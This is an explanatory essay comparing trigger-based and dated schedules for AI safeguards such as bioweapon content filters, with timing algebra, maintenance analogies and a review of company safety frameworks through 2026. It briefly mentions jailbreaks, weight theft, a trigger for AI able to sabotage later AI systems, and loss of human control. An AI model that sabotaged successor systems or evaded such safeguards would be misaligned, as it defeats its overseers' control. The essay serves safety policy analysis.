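# Trigger-based and calendar-based schedules for safeguards against dangerous AI capabilities

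## What a safeguard schedule is

A safeguard schedule is a rule, set in advance, for when work on a protective measure against a dangerous AI capability must begin, or when the measure must be in place. For example, a company or a government could require content filters, which are programs that read what people ask an AI model and what it answers, and block exchanges likely to help someone make a biological weapon. The rule could require the filters "when tests show the model could help a novice". This rule uses a *trigger*, which is a measured event, usually a test result, that brings the requirement into effect. The rule could instead require the filters "by 1 January 2027". This is a *dated schedule*, which sets calendar deadlines taken from a forecast or written into law.

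Companies have used something close to both wordings. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, second *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set a target date of 1 January 2027 for an in-house method of finding ways around its filters against chemical and biological weapons, and says it finished that work on 6 October 2026 (*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026).

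Filters use extra computing power and block legitimate work, so developers have reason not to put them on every model today. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on one of its top models by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. A safeguard schedule is a decision about when to act, made before any particular product launch is at stake.

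### Models, tests and misuse domains

These schedules mostly concern *frontier models*, meaning general-purpose AI models about as capable as the best in existence, or more so. OpenAI's Astra models were an example in late 2026. A single model can write software, summarise contracts and answer questions about virology, and its developer does not pick these abilities one by one. Even developers often find it hard to predict how and why a model will acquire new abilities, as Bengio and colleagues point out, so someone has to test for them.

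A *capability evaluation* is a test meant to establish what a model can do or can help a person do. A cheap one might be a set of biology questions. In a far more expensive one, people without relevant training work in a laboratory, some with the model and some without, and researchers compare how the two groups do on a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, describes the range between these and notes that most evaluations at the time were near the cheap end.

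A *misuse domain* is a field in which people could deliberately use a model's abilities to cause harm, such as biology or cybersecurity. Each domain has its own tests, safeguards, and rate of progress. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Self-improvement is not a misuse domain, because the main worry there is how fast AI would advance, regardless of who is using it.

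### Levels, distances and delays

If each new model is somewhat better than the last at helping a novice with a biological weapon, at some point a model will reach the *harm threshold*, the capability level at which a missing safeguard becomes dangerous. Karnofsky suggests a fairly concrete threshold, based on someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise in the field. A model reaches it if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

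A developer who waited for that level would still have to build the filters after the danger had arrived. A trigger-based schedule therefore needs a *trigger level*, a lower level of capability at which the developer must act. For the filters, this might be the ability to diagnose a problem with a laboratory project from a photograph about as well as an expert.

Writers often use "threshold" for both the trigger level and the harm threshold, which causes some confusion. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, first describes thresholds as markers of when additional action is warranted, which fits a trigger level. It then describes capability thresholds as capabilities that may pose unacceptable risk unless mitigated, which fits a harm threshold. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) separates the two levels, with a "Yellow Line"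 for early warning set below a "Red Line".

The *margin*, which Karnofsky calls a "buffer", is the distance from the trigger level up to the harm threshold. Doublings of capability are a convenient unit for measuring it. If the trigger level is the ability to do tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and the harm threshold is the ability to do four-hour tasks, the margin is two doublings. Evaluators need tests that work across the whole margin, so *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends measuring both at the critical level and within a certain margin of it, to let evaluators see a model's progress.

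The *doubling time* is the time a capability measure takes to double. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks largely on their own, could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Task length therefore at least tripled in twelve months, which is at least 1.6 doublings, so the doubling time was at most about seven and a half months.

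Two delays reduce the margin. *Lead time* is the time from the decision to act until the safeguard works. For the filters, this includes hiring a team, training the filters, and attacking them until they hold up, which might take six months. *Measurement delay* is the time from a capability's arrival until someone establishes that it exists. If a model gains the ability to coach a novice in March, and a laboratory study demonstrates this in July, the measurement delay is four months. Both delays can be long. The Frontier Model Forum warns that biological and cyber risks may take significant resources and lead time to address before deployment, and Karnofsky concedes that realistic laboratory studies take significant calendar time even in simplified form.

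A *leading indicator*, a measure that moves before the dangerous capability appears, can recover some of this time. Planners of coastal defences count moderate floods because these become frequent before severe ones do. Scores on laboratory troubleshooting questions might serve the same purpose in biology, provided they rise well before models can guide a novice through real laboratory work. But a leading indicator can still come too late. OpenAI's framework pairs a leading with a lagging indicator at its highest level for AI self-improvement. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that even the leading indicator is met only once a model does AI research better than the best humans.

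A *backstop date* is a date on which a safeguard takes effect even if no trigger has fired. If the filter rule had a backstop date of 1 January 2027, the filter would take effect on that date or when tests showed the model could help a novice, whichever came first.

### Gates and start signals

An *if-then commitment* is a promise that if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, even if that requires a delay. In Karnofsky's example, which is similar to the filters, if a model can walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction, consumers must have no easy way to get that help from it. Many of the safety frameworks that AI companies publish are based on such commitments. Karnofsky also thinks they have a political advantage, because people who expect the capability next year and people who doubt it will ever come can sign the same promise. They only have to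 agree on what should follow if it does come.

If the promise includes the words "with delay if needed", the trigger is a *gate*, and the developer may not continue development or deployment until the safeguard is ready. Without those words, the trigger is only a *start signal*, and development continues while work on the safeguard begins.

Suppose tests in January show that a model has reached the trigger level. The filters take six months to build, so they will be ready in July. In May the developer finishes its next model, which is past the harm threshold. Under a gate, the developer holds that model back until July, losing two months of sales and perhaps its lead over a competitor. Under a start signal, the model goes on sale in May, and for two months anyone can ask it for help with a weapon with no filter in place. The filters are equally late in both cases, so the choice of schedule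 determines whether the developer or the public bears the consequences of the delay.

In August 2026 OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It did so after a security incident involving its models and the AI platform Hugging Face, and after early evidence that Astra might reach OpenAI's highest cyber level. Bringing its research systems up to the new standard caused significant costs and delays. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release, and acknowledged that the new requirements slow releases down.

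Safeguards can be required at different stages. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires them before deployment for models at its "High" level, and also during development for models at its "Critical" level. Safeguards during development matter because an unreleased model can still do harm if someone steals its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and removes its protections. For this reason, Karnofsky thinks a developer shouldn't even store a model past the harm threshold without adequate security. He says this probably means, in practice, pausing development once warning signs appear.

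The tests in the filter example worked on time, but a gate closes only when somebody has noticed the capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out this weakness in a framework that halts development once a model passes the critical level, since the model may be dangerous during development before anyone detects it. It also criticizes the framework for letting the developer avoid a halt by specifying safeguards without showing that they suffice. When a safeguard is late, a gate imposes a delay instead of leaving a period without protection, but a late measurement leaves such a period under both a gate and a start signal.

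Developers can also write exceptions into a gate. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026 so that it would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. When such an exception applies, the gate serves at most as a start signal.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a rule can limit both danger and delay, though for a different danger, the loss of human control over AI. A cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe resembles a gate, in that it fixes the risk and lets the delay vary. Rules that fix how a company divides its computing power instead fix the dates and let the risk vary. Gan asks what it takes to promise both the cap and a maximum delay of twelve months. In his scenario, the final model's unprotected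 risk is about 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. At the assumed productivity, that takes at least 17.2 months even with all computing power devoted to safety research, and development may last at most 30 months. Both promises can therefore hold only if safety research is at least 0.57 times as productive as assumed, and nobody has measured how productive it is. The inputs are one forecasting group's judgements, so the figures are more useful for illustrating the conflict between the two promises than for estimating its size. The same conflict arises with filters, because a developer can promise the public no exposure and its investors a short delay only if the filters are ready soon enough.

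A schedule may use both a start signal at a low level of capability and a gate at a higher one. Experts seem to favour something like this. In a survey of 166 experts in autumn 2024, participants generally agreed that different types of threshold should serve different purposes, such as deciding on closer scrutiny, extra mitigations, a pause in development or permission to deploy (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). Dates can also serve different purposes. "By 1 January 2027" could mean that no unfiltered model may be on sale after that day, or only that a team hopes to be finished by then.

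### Why growth rates matter

In an invented example, AI capability is two doublings below the harm threshold in both cyber and biology on 1 January 2026. It then doubles every four months in cyber and every nine months in biology, so it reaches the threshold on 1 September 2026 in cyber and on 1 July 2027 in biology. Safeguards due on 1 January 2027 would come four months late in cyber and six months early in biology.

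If a trigger with a margin of two doublings in each domain replaces the date, it gives eight months' warning in cyber and eighteen in biology. A safeguard with a lead time of twelve months is then ready four months late in cyber and six months early in biology, even though the tests worked perfectly in both.

Trigger-based and calendar-based schedules are less separate in practice than their definitions suggest. People who set a trigger don't need to predict when the capability will arrive, but if they choose a margin of two doublings, they are guessing that two doublings will last long enough. Someone also has to decide when to build the tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) favours policies keyed to capability triggers but still advises planning for the shorter of the plausible timelines, arguing that building tests too soon does much less harm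 than being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability. Karnofsky derives a calendar-based plan from a trigger, since a company that expects the capability in N years can work out what staff and security it needs by then.

### Three questions for comparing schedules

On a dated schedule, an error in forecasting when a capability will arrive makes the safeguards start too early or too late. If AI capabilities in biology advance twice as fast as the forecasters expected, the filters still start on 1 January 2027 unless somebody revises the date in time. A trigger-based schedule avoids this problem because the trigger is tied to the capability itself. But if the capability advances faster than expected, there is less time between the trigger and the dangerous capability.

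A calendar-based schedule copes better with wrong or slow measurements, because the filters are due on a set date whatever the tests show. Under a trigger-based schedule, if a test underrates the model, the model can pass the harm threshold without setting off the trigger, so nobody starts work on the filters. If a test overrates the model, the filters are introduced too soon and block research.

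A safeguard schedule needs to leave enough time to build the response. An accurate and prompt test result is of little use if the filters take a year to build and the harm threshold is three months away. A law has the same problem if it gives developers three months to do work that takes a year.

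## The arithmetic of being on time

A safeguard is on time if it is working by the day AI capability reaches the harm threshold. Whether it is ready by then depends on how far away the threshold is, how fast capability grows, and how long people take to notice and respond. Simple algebra shows which of these a planner has to get right under each kind of schedule.

D is the distance from today's best models to the harm threshold, in doublings. The growth rate g is in doublings per month, or one divided by the doubling time in months. The measurement delay m and the lead time L are also in months. We assume at first that growth is steady, that the trigger is only a start signal, and that people can use each new model as soon as it exists.

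### The two conditions

Capability reaches the harm threshold after D/g months, so a safeguard with a date is on time if

date ≤ D / g

The date is the day on which the safeguard must work. The developer has to start building it L months earlier.

With a trigger, capability first reaches the trigger level. Evaluators establish this m months later, and the developer finishes the safeguard L months after that. In the meantime capability has grown by g × (m + L) doublings. If the margin is smaller than this, capability passes the harm threshold before the safeguard works. The safeguard is therefore on time if

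margin ≥ g × (m + L)

The required margin does not depend on the distance D. A developer six doublings from the threshold needs the same margin as one twenty doublings away, if their growth rates and delays are the same, because neither starts work until its capability is within the margin of the threshold.

The growth rate is in both conditions, and nobody knows it in advance. Suppose a planner expects a certain doubling time and sets the date for the day the threshold should arrive. If the true doubling time is different, the safeguard is late by

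D × (expected doubling time − true doubling time)

months, where a negative number means that it is early. If the planner uses the same expectation to pick the smallest sufficient margin, the safeguard is late by

margin × (expected doubling time − true doubling time)

So an error in forecasting growth affects the whole remaining distance to the threshold if the planner uses a date, but only the margin if the planner uses a trigger. The margin is the capability growth the planner expects in the last m + L months before the threshold. A planner who uses a date may have to forecast six years of growth correctly, while one who uses a trigger has to forecast only the final year correctly.

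*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the interval at which consequential capability changes reach deployment with the time needed to assess them and put an adequate response in place. It notes that a response slower than this interval does not by itself mean that protection is falling behind, since the size of each change and the existing safety margins also matter. The margin condition gives the same answer. For example, if a new model arrives every four months, each is one doubling better than the last, and the response takes twelve months, a margin of three doublings is still enough.

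### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Today's best models can do tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and the harm threshold is at 64-hour tasks, six doublings away. The measurement delay is three months and the lead time is nine, so the full response takes twelve months. The true doubling time could be 4, 4.7, 8 or 12 months. The 8 and 4.7 months are successive estimates for cyber tasks from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). The 4 and 12 months represent a somewhat faster and a much slower case.

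One planner expects a doubling every seven months and sets a date of month 42. Another expects a doubling every eight months and chooses a margin of 1.5 doublings, which would last twelve months at that rate. This puts the trigger 4.5 doublings above today's level, at tasks of about 23 hours. The table shows the results for both planners, and for a second date and a second trigger.

| True doubling time | Harm threshold reached | Date at month 42 | Trigger at 4.5 doublings | Date at month 24 | Trigger at 3 doublings |
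|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | month 24 | 18 months late | 6 months late | on time | on time |
| 4.7 months | month 28.2 | 13.8 months late | 5 months late | 4.2 months early | 2.1 months early |
| 8 months | month 48 | 6 months early | on time | 24 months early | 12 months early |
| 12 months | month 72 | 30 months early | 6 months early | 48 months early | 24 months early |

In the four-month case, models reach 23-hour tasks in month 18, evaluators establish this in month 21, and the safeguard starts working in month 30. Models reach the harm threshold in month 24, so there is no protection for six months, compared with eighteen months under the calendar-based schedule.

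This comparison isn't fair, because the two planners started from different forecasts. If both had expected a doubling every eight months, the calendar planner would have set the date at month 48, which would be 24 months late if doubling took four months instead. The trigger would be a quarter as late, because its margin is a quarter of the distance. Both planners still leave the public exposed if growth is fast, and a planner who wants to avoid this should design for the fastest growth that seems plausible.

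If the fastest plausible rate is a doubling every four months, the latest safe date is month 24. The smallest safe margin is three doublings, which puts the trigger level at eight-hour tasks. As the last two columns show, the safeguard is never late under either schedule, so both give the same protection. When growth is slower, the safeguard is early under both, but the trigger makes it early by half as much. With a doubling time of twelve months, a developer using the date runs filters for four years before anybody needs them, while one using the trigger runs them for two. That difference is considerable if the filters block legitimate research.

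The trigger also makes the safeguard less late if capability grows faster than the planner thought plausible. If capability doubles every three months, it reaches the threshold in month 18. The calendar-based safeguard is then six months late and the trigger-based one is three months late.

### When both schedules mean starting now

The trigger is early by half as much as the date because the response takes 12 months, which is half of the 24 months left at the fastest plausible rate. If the response took 6 months, the trigger would be early by a quarter as much as the date, and if it took 18 months, by three quarters as much.

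If the response takes 24 months, with three months still for measurement and 21 for lead time, the start date is the same under both schedules. At a doubling every four months, the margin has to be six doublings. That is the entire distance to the harm threshold, so the trigger level is today's level. Evaluators take three months to confirm that models can do one-hour tasks, the developer starts in month 3, and the safeguard works in month 24. A planner who needs the safeguard by month 24 also has to start in month 3. The results are the same at every growth rate in the table. Everyone already knows that models can do one-hour tasks, so there is no reason to spend three months confirming it, and the developer should start now under either schedule.

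If the response takes longer than 24 months, neither a date nor a start signal can guarantee protection in the fastest case. The developer then has to shorten the lead time or hold models back.

Delay can also bring this limit closer. Suppose a safeguard's response takes twelve months, and a government spends the first year deciding between a date and a trigger for it. If capability doubles every four months, three of the six doublings have happened by then, and twelve months are left. The response needs all of that time, so it would have to start immediately under either schedule, and the choice no longer matters.

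Triggers are most useful when the dangerous capability is far away and people can respond quickly. A software filter that a company can build in half a year is a good candidate. A national programme to secure hospital networks probably isn't, if it takes several years and the capability could arrive in two at the fastest plausible rate of growth. A planner who thinks such fast growth is unlikely may still want to wait, but that judgement depends on the downsides of acting early, which the timing conditions don't include.

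### Allowing for jumps and test noise

A new model is sometimes far better than the trend predicts, as AISI found with two models in 2026. If capability is just below the trigger level and the next model is one doubling above the trend, that model uses up one doubling of the margin before the trigger fires. Tests can also underrate a model, and an error of half a doubling makes the trigger fire half a doubling too late.

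Let J be the largest sudden jump a planner wants to guard against, and e the largest amount by which a test might underrate a model, both in doublings. The condition becomes

margin ≥ g × (m + L) + J + e

Allowing for a jump of one doubling and a test error of half a doubling raises the margin in the four-month case from 3 doublings to 4.5. This lowers the trigger from eight-hour tasks to tasks of just under three hours.

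A planner who sets a date also needs allowances for sudden jumps in capability and for tests that underestimate today's models, since either would bring the harm threshold nearer. With the same allowances as for the trigger, the date moves from month 24 to month 18. If capability then doubles every eight months, with no jump and no test error, the safeguard is 30 months early with the date and 24 months early with the trigger. The trigger saves six months, compared with twelve without the allowances. Poor tests and jumpy progress therefore remove much of the reason for having a trigger, even when the planner has allowed for them properly.

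Jumps in capability affect the two schedules differently. Under a trigger-based schedule, a jump well below the trigger level does no harm, because the trigger fires sooner. A jump across the trigger level, or between it and the harm threshold, reduces the margin. Under a calendar-based schedule, any jump before the harm threshold reduces the margin, because the danger arrives sooner while the safeguard's date stays the same.

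Companies have recognised the need for a margin but have not always worked out its size. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) describes early-warning tests with a "safety buffer" to cover the gap between rounds of testing. The company aimed to test its models every time effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. The measurement delay should include the gap between rounds. If a model crosses the trigger level the day after a round of tests, the next round is three months away, and a laboratory study that takes another four months brings the delay to seven months.

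*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives a later version of the company's framework 10 percent for evaluation frequency, partly because the company does not explain what the buffer is or what determines how often it tests. The paper also objects to testing whenever a model shows meaningful new capabilities. It argues that by the time anyone notices a jump, the jump may be too large to prepare mitigations for, so tests should be frequent and run at a fixed pace. The margin condition supports this, because a planner can't choose a margin without a limit on m, and a fixed pace sets one.

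A slow test, such as a three-month study, spans more doublings when growth is faster, but an insensitive test misses the same number of doublings at any speed, which is why e stands outside the brackets. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models insensitive tests. Each test has some rate of detecting a given level of danger, and the evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test has detected. In one example, where danger rises by one unit per step, quadrupling the tests' detection rate cuts the expected lag in noticing a threshold from 1.5 steps to 0.5.

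In that illustration, even the weaker tests never detect the crossing in just under 10 percent of cases. When Bova and colleagues assume that the detection rate collapses soon after the threshold, this rises to 40 percent. The numbers are made up, but they suggest that tests have to keep working above the level at which the trigger should fire. Otherwise, a model that the tests miss once may never set off the trigger, and no finite value of e would be enough.

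### Reorder points in stock control

Shops and factories solved a version of this problem long ago. A shopkeeper who waits until the shelf is empty before reordering will have nothing to sell until the delivery comes. So the shopkeeper reorders while some stock is left, and the *reorder point* is the amount of stock at which to do so. Willems (2001), in *Inventory Basics*, sets it as

reorder point = mean demand during the lead time + safety stock

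Remaining stock corresponds to the distance to the harm threshold, daily demand to the growth of capability, and running out to passing the threshold without a safeguard. Mean demand during the lead time corresponds to g × (m + L), and safety stock to the allowances for jumps and test noise. According to NC State's *Safety Stock Analysis*, safety stock also protects against uncertain lead times, a risk that a developer who has never built a particular safeguard should take seriously.

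Willems also shows how periodic checks increase the stock a factory must have on hand or on order. In his example, a bottle maker sells an average of 200 bottles a day, with a standard deviation of about 11. The factory counts its plastic every ten working days, and deliveries take five. Its stock and outstanding orders must therefore cover fifteen days, or 3,000 bottles plus about 85 for safety. By the same method, a factory that monitored stock continuously would need to cover only five days, or 1,000 bottles plus about 49. The interval between checks adds to the lead time just as the measurement delay does.

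The safety stock is small here because the factory knows average demand very well. Busy and quiet days largely cancel out, so a lead time four times as long only doubles the uncertainty. With AI, the average growth rate is unknown. If the true doubling time could be anything from four to twelve months, capability may double between one and three times in a year, and between two and six times in two years. Doubling the response time doubles the uncertainty because a planner who has underestimated the growth rate makes the same error every month, and the errors add up.

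The bottle maker can also choose to run out of stock in 2 percent of order cycles, and can check that rate over many cycles. A developer can't check a failure rate this way because it passes each harm threshold only once, so the fastest plausible growth rate is a better basis for the margin than an average with a safety factor added.

### Warning periods in maintenance

This is already the usual practice in maintenance. Many machines show signs of wear before they fail, such as vibration in a bearing. ABS's *Guidance Notes on Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (2004), written for ship operators, describe the *P-F interval*, or warning period, which is the time between point P, when an inspector can first detect that a failure has begun, and point F, when the equipment stops performing its function.

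In ABS's example, the warning period is six months and inspectors check once a month. A fault that becomes detectable just after an inspection is found a month later, so the operator must be able to act within the remaining five months. If P is the trigger level and F is the harm threshold, this is the margin condition in months instead of doublings. The time the margin lasts, minus the measurement delay, must be at least the lead time.

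Warning periods usually differ between machines. In its 2005 maintenance manual, NAVAIR, the US Navy's command for aircraft systems, gives an example of three similar parts with intervals of 920, 700 and 650 hours. Where a failure would endanger people, NAVAIR tells maintenance planners to use the shortest interval, even though this looks overcautious for most parts. In the worked example, a margin of 1.5 doublings lasts 18 months in the slowest case and six in the fastest, so a planner following the Navy's rule has to use six months. ABS would go further and set the inspection interval substantially below the shortest likely warning period.

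If the shortest interval is unknown or too short to be practical, NAVAIR advises looking for a sign that appears earlier in the wear. If there is none, planners should choose another type of task, such as replacing the part at a fixed age. The equivalent for AI would be to look for a better leading indicator and, if nobody finds one, to switch to a date. This order seems sensible because it favors a trigger, but only if the trigger gives a warning of known minimum length.

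Maintenance engineers put little faith in age limits alone. WBDG, a reference site for building engineers, cites a finding by Nowlan and Heap, whose work shaped the field, that a policy based only on a maximum operating age has little or no effect on the failure rate. I doubt that this finding fully carries over to dated safeguards, though it would count strongly against them if it did. Many machine parts fail at no particular age, but AI capability has so far risen with time, so the date gives at least some information about when danger will come.

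*The influence of practical factors on the benefits of condition-based maintenance* (de Jonge, Teunter and Tinga, 2017) compares maintenance based on a machine's measured condition with maintenance based on the calendar. It finds that the advantage of measuring depends strongly on how the machine deteriorates, how severe a failure is, how long the repair takes to set up, how accurate the measurements are, and how much variation there is in the level at which machines fail. Most of these factors have a counterpart in the timing conditions. Setup time corresponds to the lead time, measurement accuracy to the test error, and variation in the failure level to uncertainty about the harm threshold.

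Operators can also learn from experience in a way that AI developers can't. In another of ABS' examples, weekly tests detect the onset of failure in several pumps, but scheduling problems delay repairs for six to eight weeks. The pumps keep running, so the operator learns that the warning period is probably at least six weeks. To learn the same thing about a harm threshold, a developer would have to leave the safeguard unfinished and wait to see whether anything terrible happened.

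### What the model leaves out

Whether a trigger has an advantage over a fixed date depends partly on when the growth rate changes. Suppose the date is set at month 24 and the trigger at three doublings below the harm threshold, both chosen for a doubling time of four months. Capability doubles every four months until it reaches the trigger level in month 12, then every two months after that, so it reaches the harm threshold in month 18. Both safeguards take effect in month 24, six months late. The trigger has no advantage here because growth sped up only after it fired.

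If the unexpectedly fast growth comes earlier, the trigger does better. Suppose the first three doublings take two months each and the last three take four. The threshold again arrives in month 18, and the calendar-based safeguard is again six months late. But capability reaches the trigger level in month 6, so the trigger-based safeguard is ready in month 18, on time. A trigger corrects for changes in growth before it fires, but not after. This is a weakness if AI systems speed up AI research, since growth might then be fastest in the last stretch.

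The model also treats the harm threshold as known. Suppose models become dangerous at 32-hour tasks instead of 64-hour tasks, one doubling sooner. With a doubling time of four months, the threshold arrives in month 20, and both the date at month 24 and the trigger at three doublings produce a safeguard four months late. Overestimating the threshold makes the safeguard late by the same number of months under either schedule, so choosing a trigger over a date doesn't help. A planner who is unsure where the danger begins can instead use a lower estimate of the threshold.

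Finally, the conditions are for a start signal. If the trigger is a gate and everyone obeys it, capability stops growing once evaluators have established that a model has reached the trigger level. The margin then has to cover only the measurement delay, along with any jump and test error:

margin ≥ g × m + J + e

In the four-month case without jumps or errors, this margin is 0.75 doublings instead of 3, so the trigger level could be as high as 38-hour tasks. With this smaller margin, the developer must wait nine months while the safeguard is built. If a competitor continues development during those nine months, capability keeps growing, and protecting the public still requires a margin of three doublings.

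## How capability triggers work, and whether they hold when they fire

A trigger-based schedule turns a worry about AI into an obligation in six steps: a threat model, a harm threshold, a trigger level, a test, a formal determination and a required safeguard. The timing conditions are based on the assumption that the developer does what the rule requires once the trigger fires. Triggers have fired at two leading companies since May 2025, so we can check this assumption against what those companies did.

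### From a threat model to a safeguard

A *threat model* describes who might use an AI model to do what harm, and how. In Karnofsky's example, an AI model takes the place of an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, which greatly increases the number of people who could make such weapons. Planners use the threat model to set the harm threshold, which in this example depends on how well the AI model can coach a beginner, not on how much biology it can recite.

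The ideal test would have ordinary people try to build a weapon with the model's help, but nobody can allow that. Karnofsky suggests a study in which a human expert stands in for the model. Volunteers work on a harmless project, and only some of them can message the expert. Researchers learn which steps defeat beginners and when advice gets them past those steps, but not how any existing model performs. To test a model, they can ask it the volunteers' questions and compare its answers with the expert's. The photograph test mentioned earlier comes from this method. It suits a trigger level because answering one question well is easier than guiding someone through months of work.

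Next, someone has to declare that a model has reached the trigger level. Test scores are rarely conclusive, since a model may have memorised similar questions or might have scored higher with better prompts. The declaration creates an obligation to apply safeguards, and whoever makes it knows how much of a burden that will be.

Karnofsky's rule then requires two safeguards. The developer may offer the model only in ways that would reliably prevent even a determined person from getting weapons advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists are highly unlikely to get the weights. Neither safeguard is enough alone. Thieves can strip the protections from stolen weights, and users of a securely stored model can still find *jailbreaks*, patterns of dialogue that get it to break its rules.

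Karnofsky argues that people can sign on to a capability trigger without agreeing on when the danger will come. But they still need to agree on the fastest growth in capabilities worth preparing for, and on what happens if the test results are inconclusive, as they usually have been.

### Origins and current rules

Karnofsky developed the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, under the name "responsible scaling policies". He later joined Anthropic, and in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) he recalls three goals: a public rule would push companies to get safeguards ready in time, practices that companies had tried out could become the basis for regulation, and testing would build common knowledge about whether models were becoming dangerous. He writes that a long voluntary pause was never a core goal. METR's first post on these policies already suggested that a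 company could keep developing if its rivals' work was unacceptably dangerous and it had exhausted other ways of stopping them, provided it said openly that its own work was no longer safe.

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and promised to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that 11 companies besides Anthropic had similar frameworks by early 2026. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require leading developers to publish such frameworks. Karnofsky doesn't think any regulation has come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause, so the companies still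 write their own triggers.

The table compares three of these frameworks. The Anthropic row follows Williams and Freund's account of the February 2026 policy, which Anthropic has since amended. The OpenAI row comes from the company's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which it has been rewriting since August 2026. The Google DeepMind row follows Karnofsky's description of the original 2024 rules, which the company has since revised.

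| Company | What fires the trigger | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | Ability to help with chemical or biological weapons; AI that doubles the pace of AI progress; ability to sabotage later AI systems | Anthropic; its board must approve the risk report if the case for going ahead rests partly on comparison with rivals | Weapons: at least the existing ASL-3 protections. AI research: work on published safety goals. Sabotage: disclosure of capabilities and monitoring. No promise to pause |
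| OpenAI (2025) | "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cyber, or AI self-improvement | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | High: no deployment until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Critical: safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind (2024) | Early-warning tests suggesting that a model is near a critical capability level | Google DeepMind, which chooses safeguards case by case | If safeguards are not ready: a hold on deployment or development, or extra measures such as more precise tests |

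In every row, the company that determines whether a trigger has fired would also bear the consequences. The rules also give companies ways to avoid stopping. Google DeepMind could respond to a warning with further tests, and in 2025 OpenAI added an exception for competition. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

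Fortune also reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing "high risk" ones with precautions. This somewhat exaggerates the change, because Karnofsky's 2024 description of the old rule shows that the medium limit applied to the score *after* safeguards. A highly capable model could already qualify if its safeguards were good enough. The new version's vagueness about safeguards may be a greater weakness. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the time, calls the new structure more sensible than the old one, but objects that OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that safeguards work, which leaves little of a commitment.

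### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

Anthropic's trigger for ASL-3 fired in May 2025, although the company had not shown that a model could coach a novice through making a weapon. According to Karnofsky, it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Over nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The trigger fired because Anthropic treated doubt as sufficient, and it would not have fired by February 2026 if the policy had required proof of danger.

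The required safeguards were ready. The most important were classifiers, the kind of filter described at the start. Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have made its models so hard to jailbreak without something like the policy, mostly because the work depended on many people, most of whom had other priorities. Engineers had to build the filters into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose legitimate work the filters blocked, rule on requests for exemptions, and get the companies that resell the models to apply the same rules. In his view, a publicly declared goal, with an officer responsible for it, gave them a reason to cooperate.

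Karnofsky is less sure that the result was worth the effort, and calls the security half of ASL-3 a mixed success. The policy led Anthropic to limit how much data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to copy out a model's weights. But employees disagreed about whether the standard required protection even against technically skilled colleagues with authorised access to the weights. Karnofsky thinks the stricter reading was unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic would probably have met the looser one without the new data limits.

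### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent, and in cybersecurity in February 2026, with the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. The system cards, the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its models, describe both decisions as precautions. OpenAI announced each decision when it released the model, so outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards delayed either release.

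The first Critical determination was a more public test. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach the Critical level in cyber. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The determination came about seven months after the first High determination in cyber.

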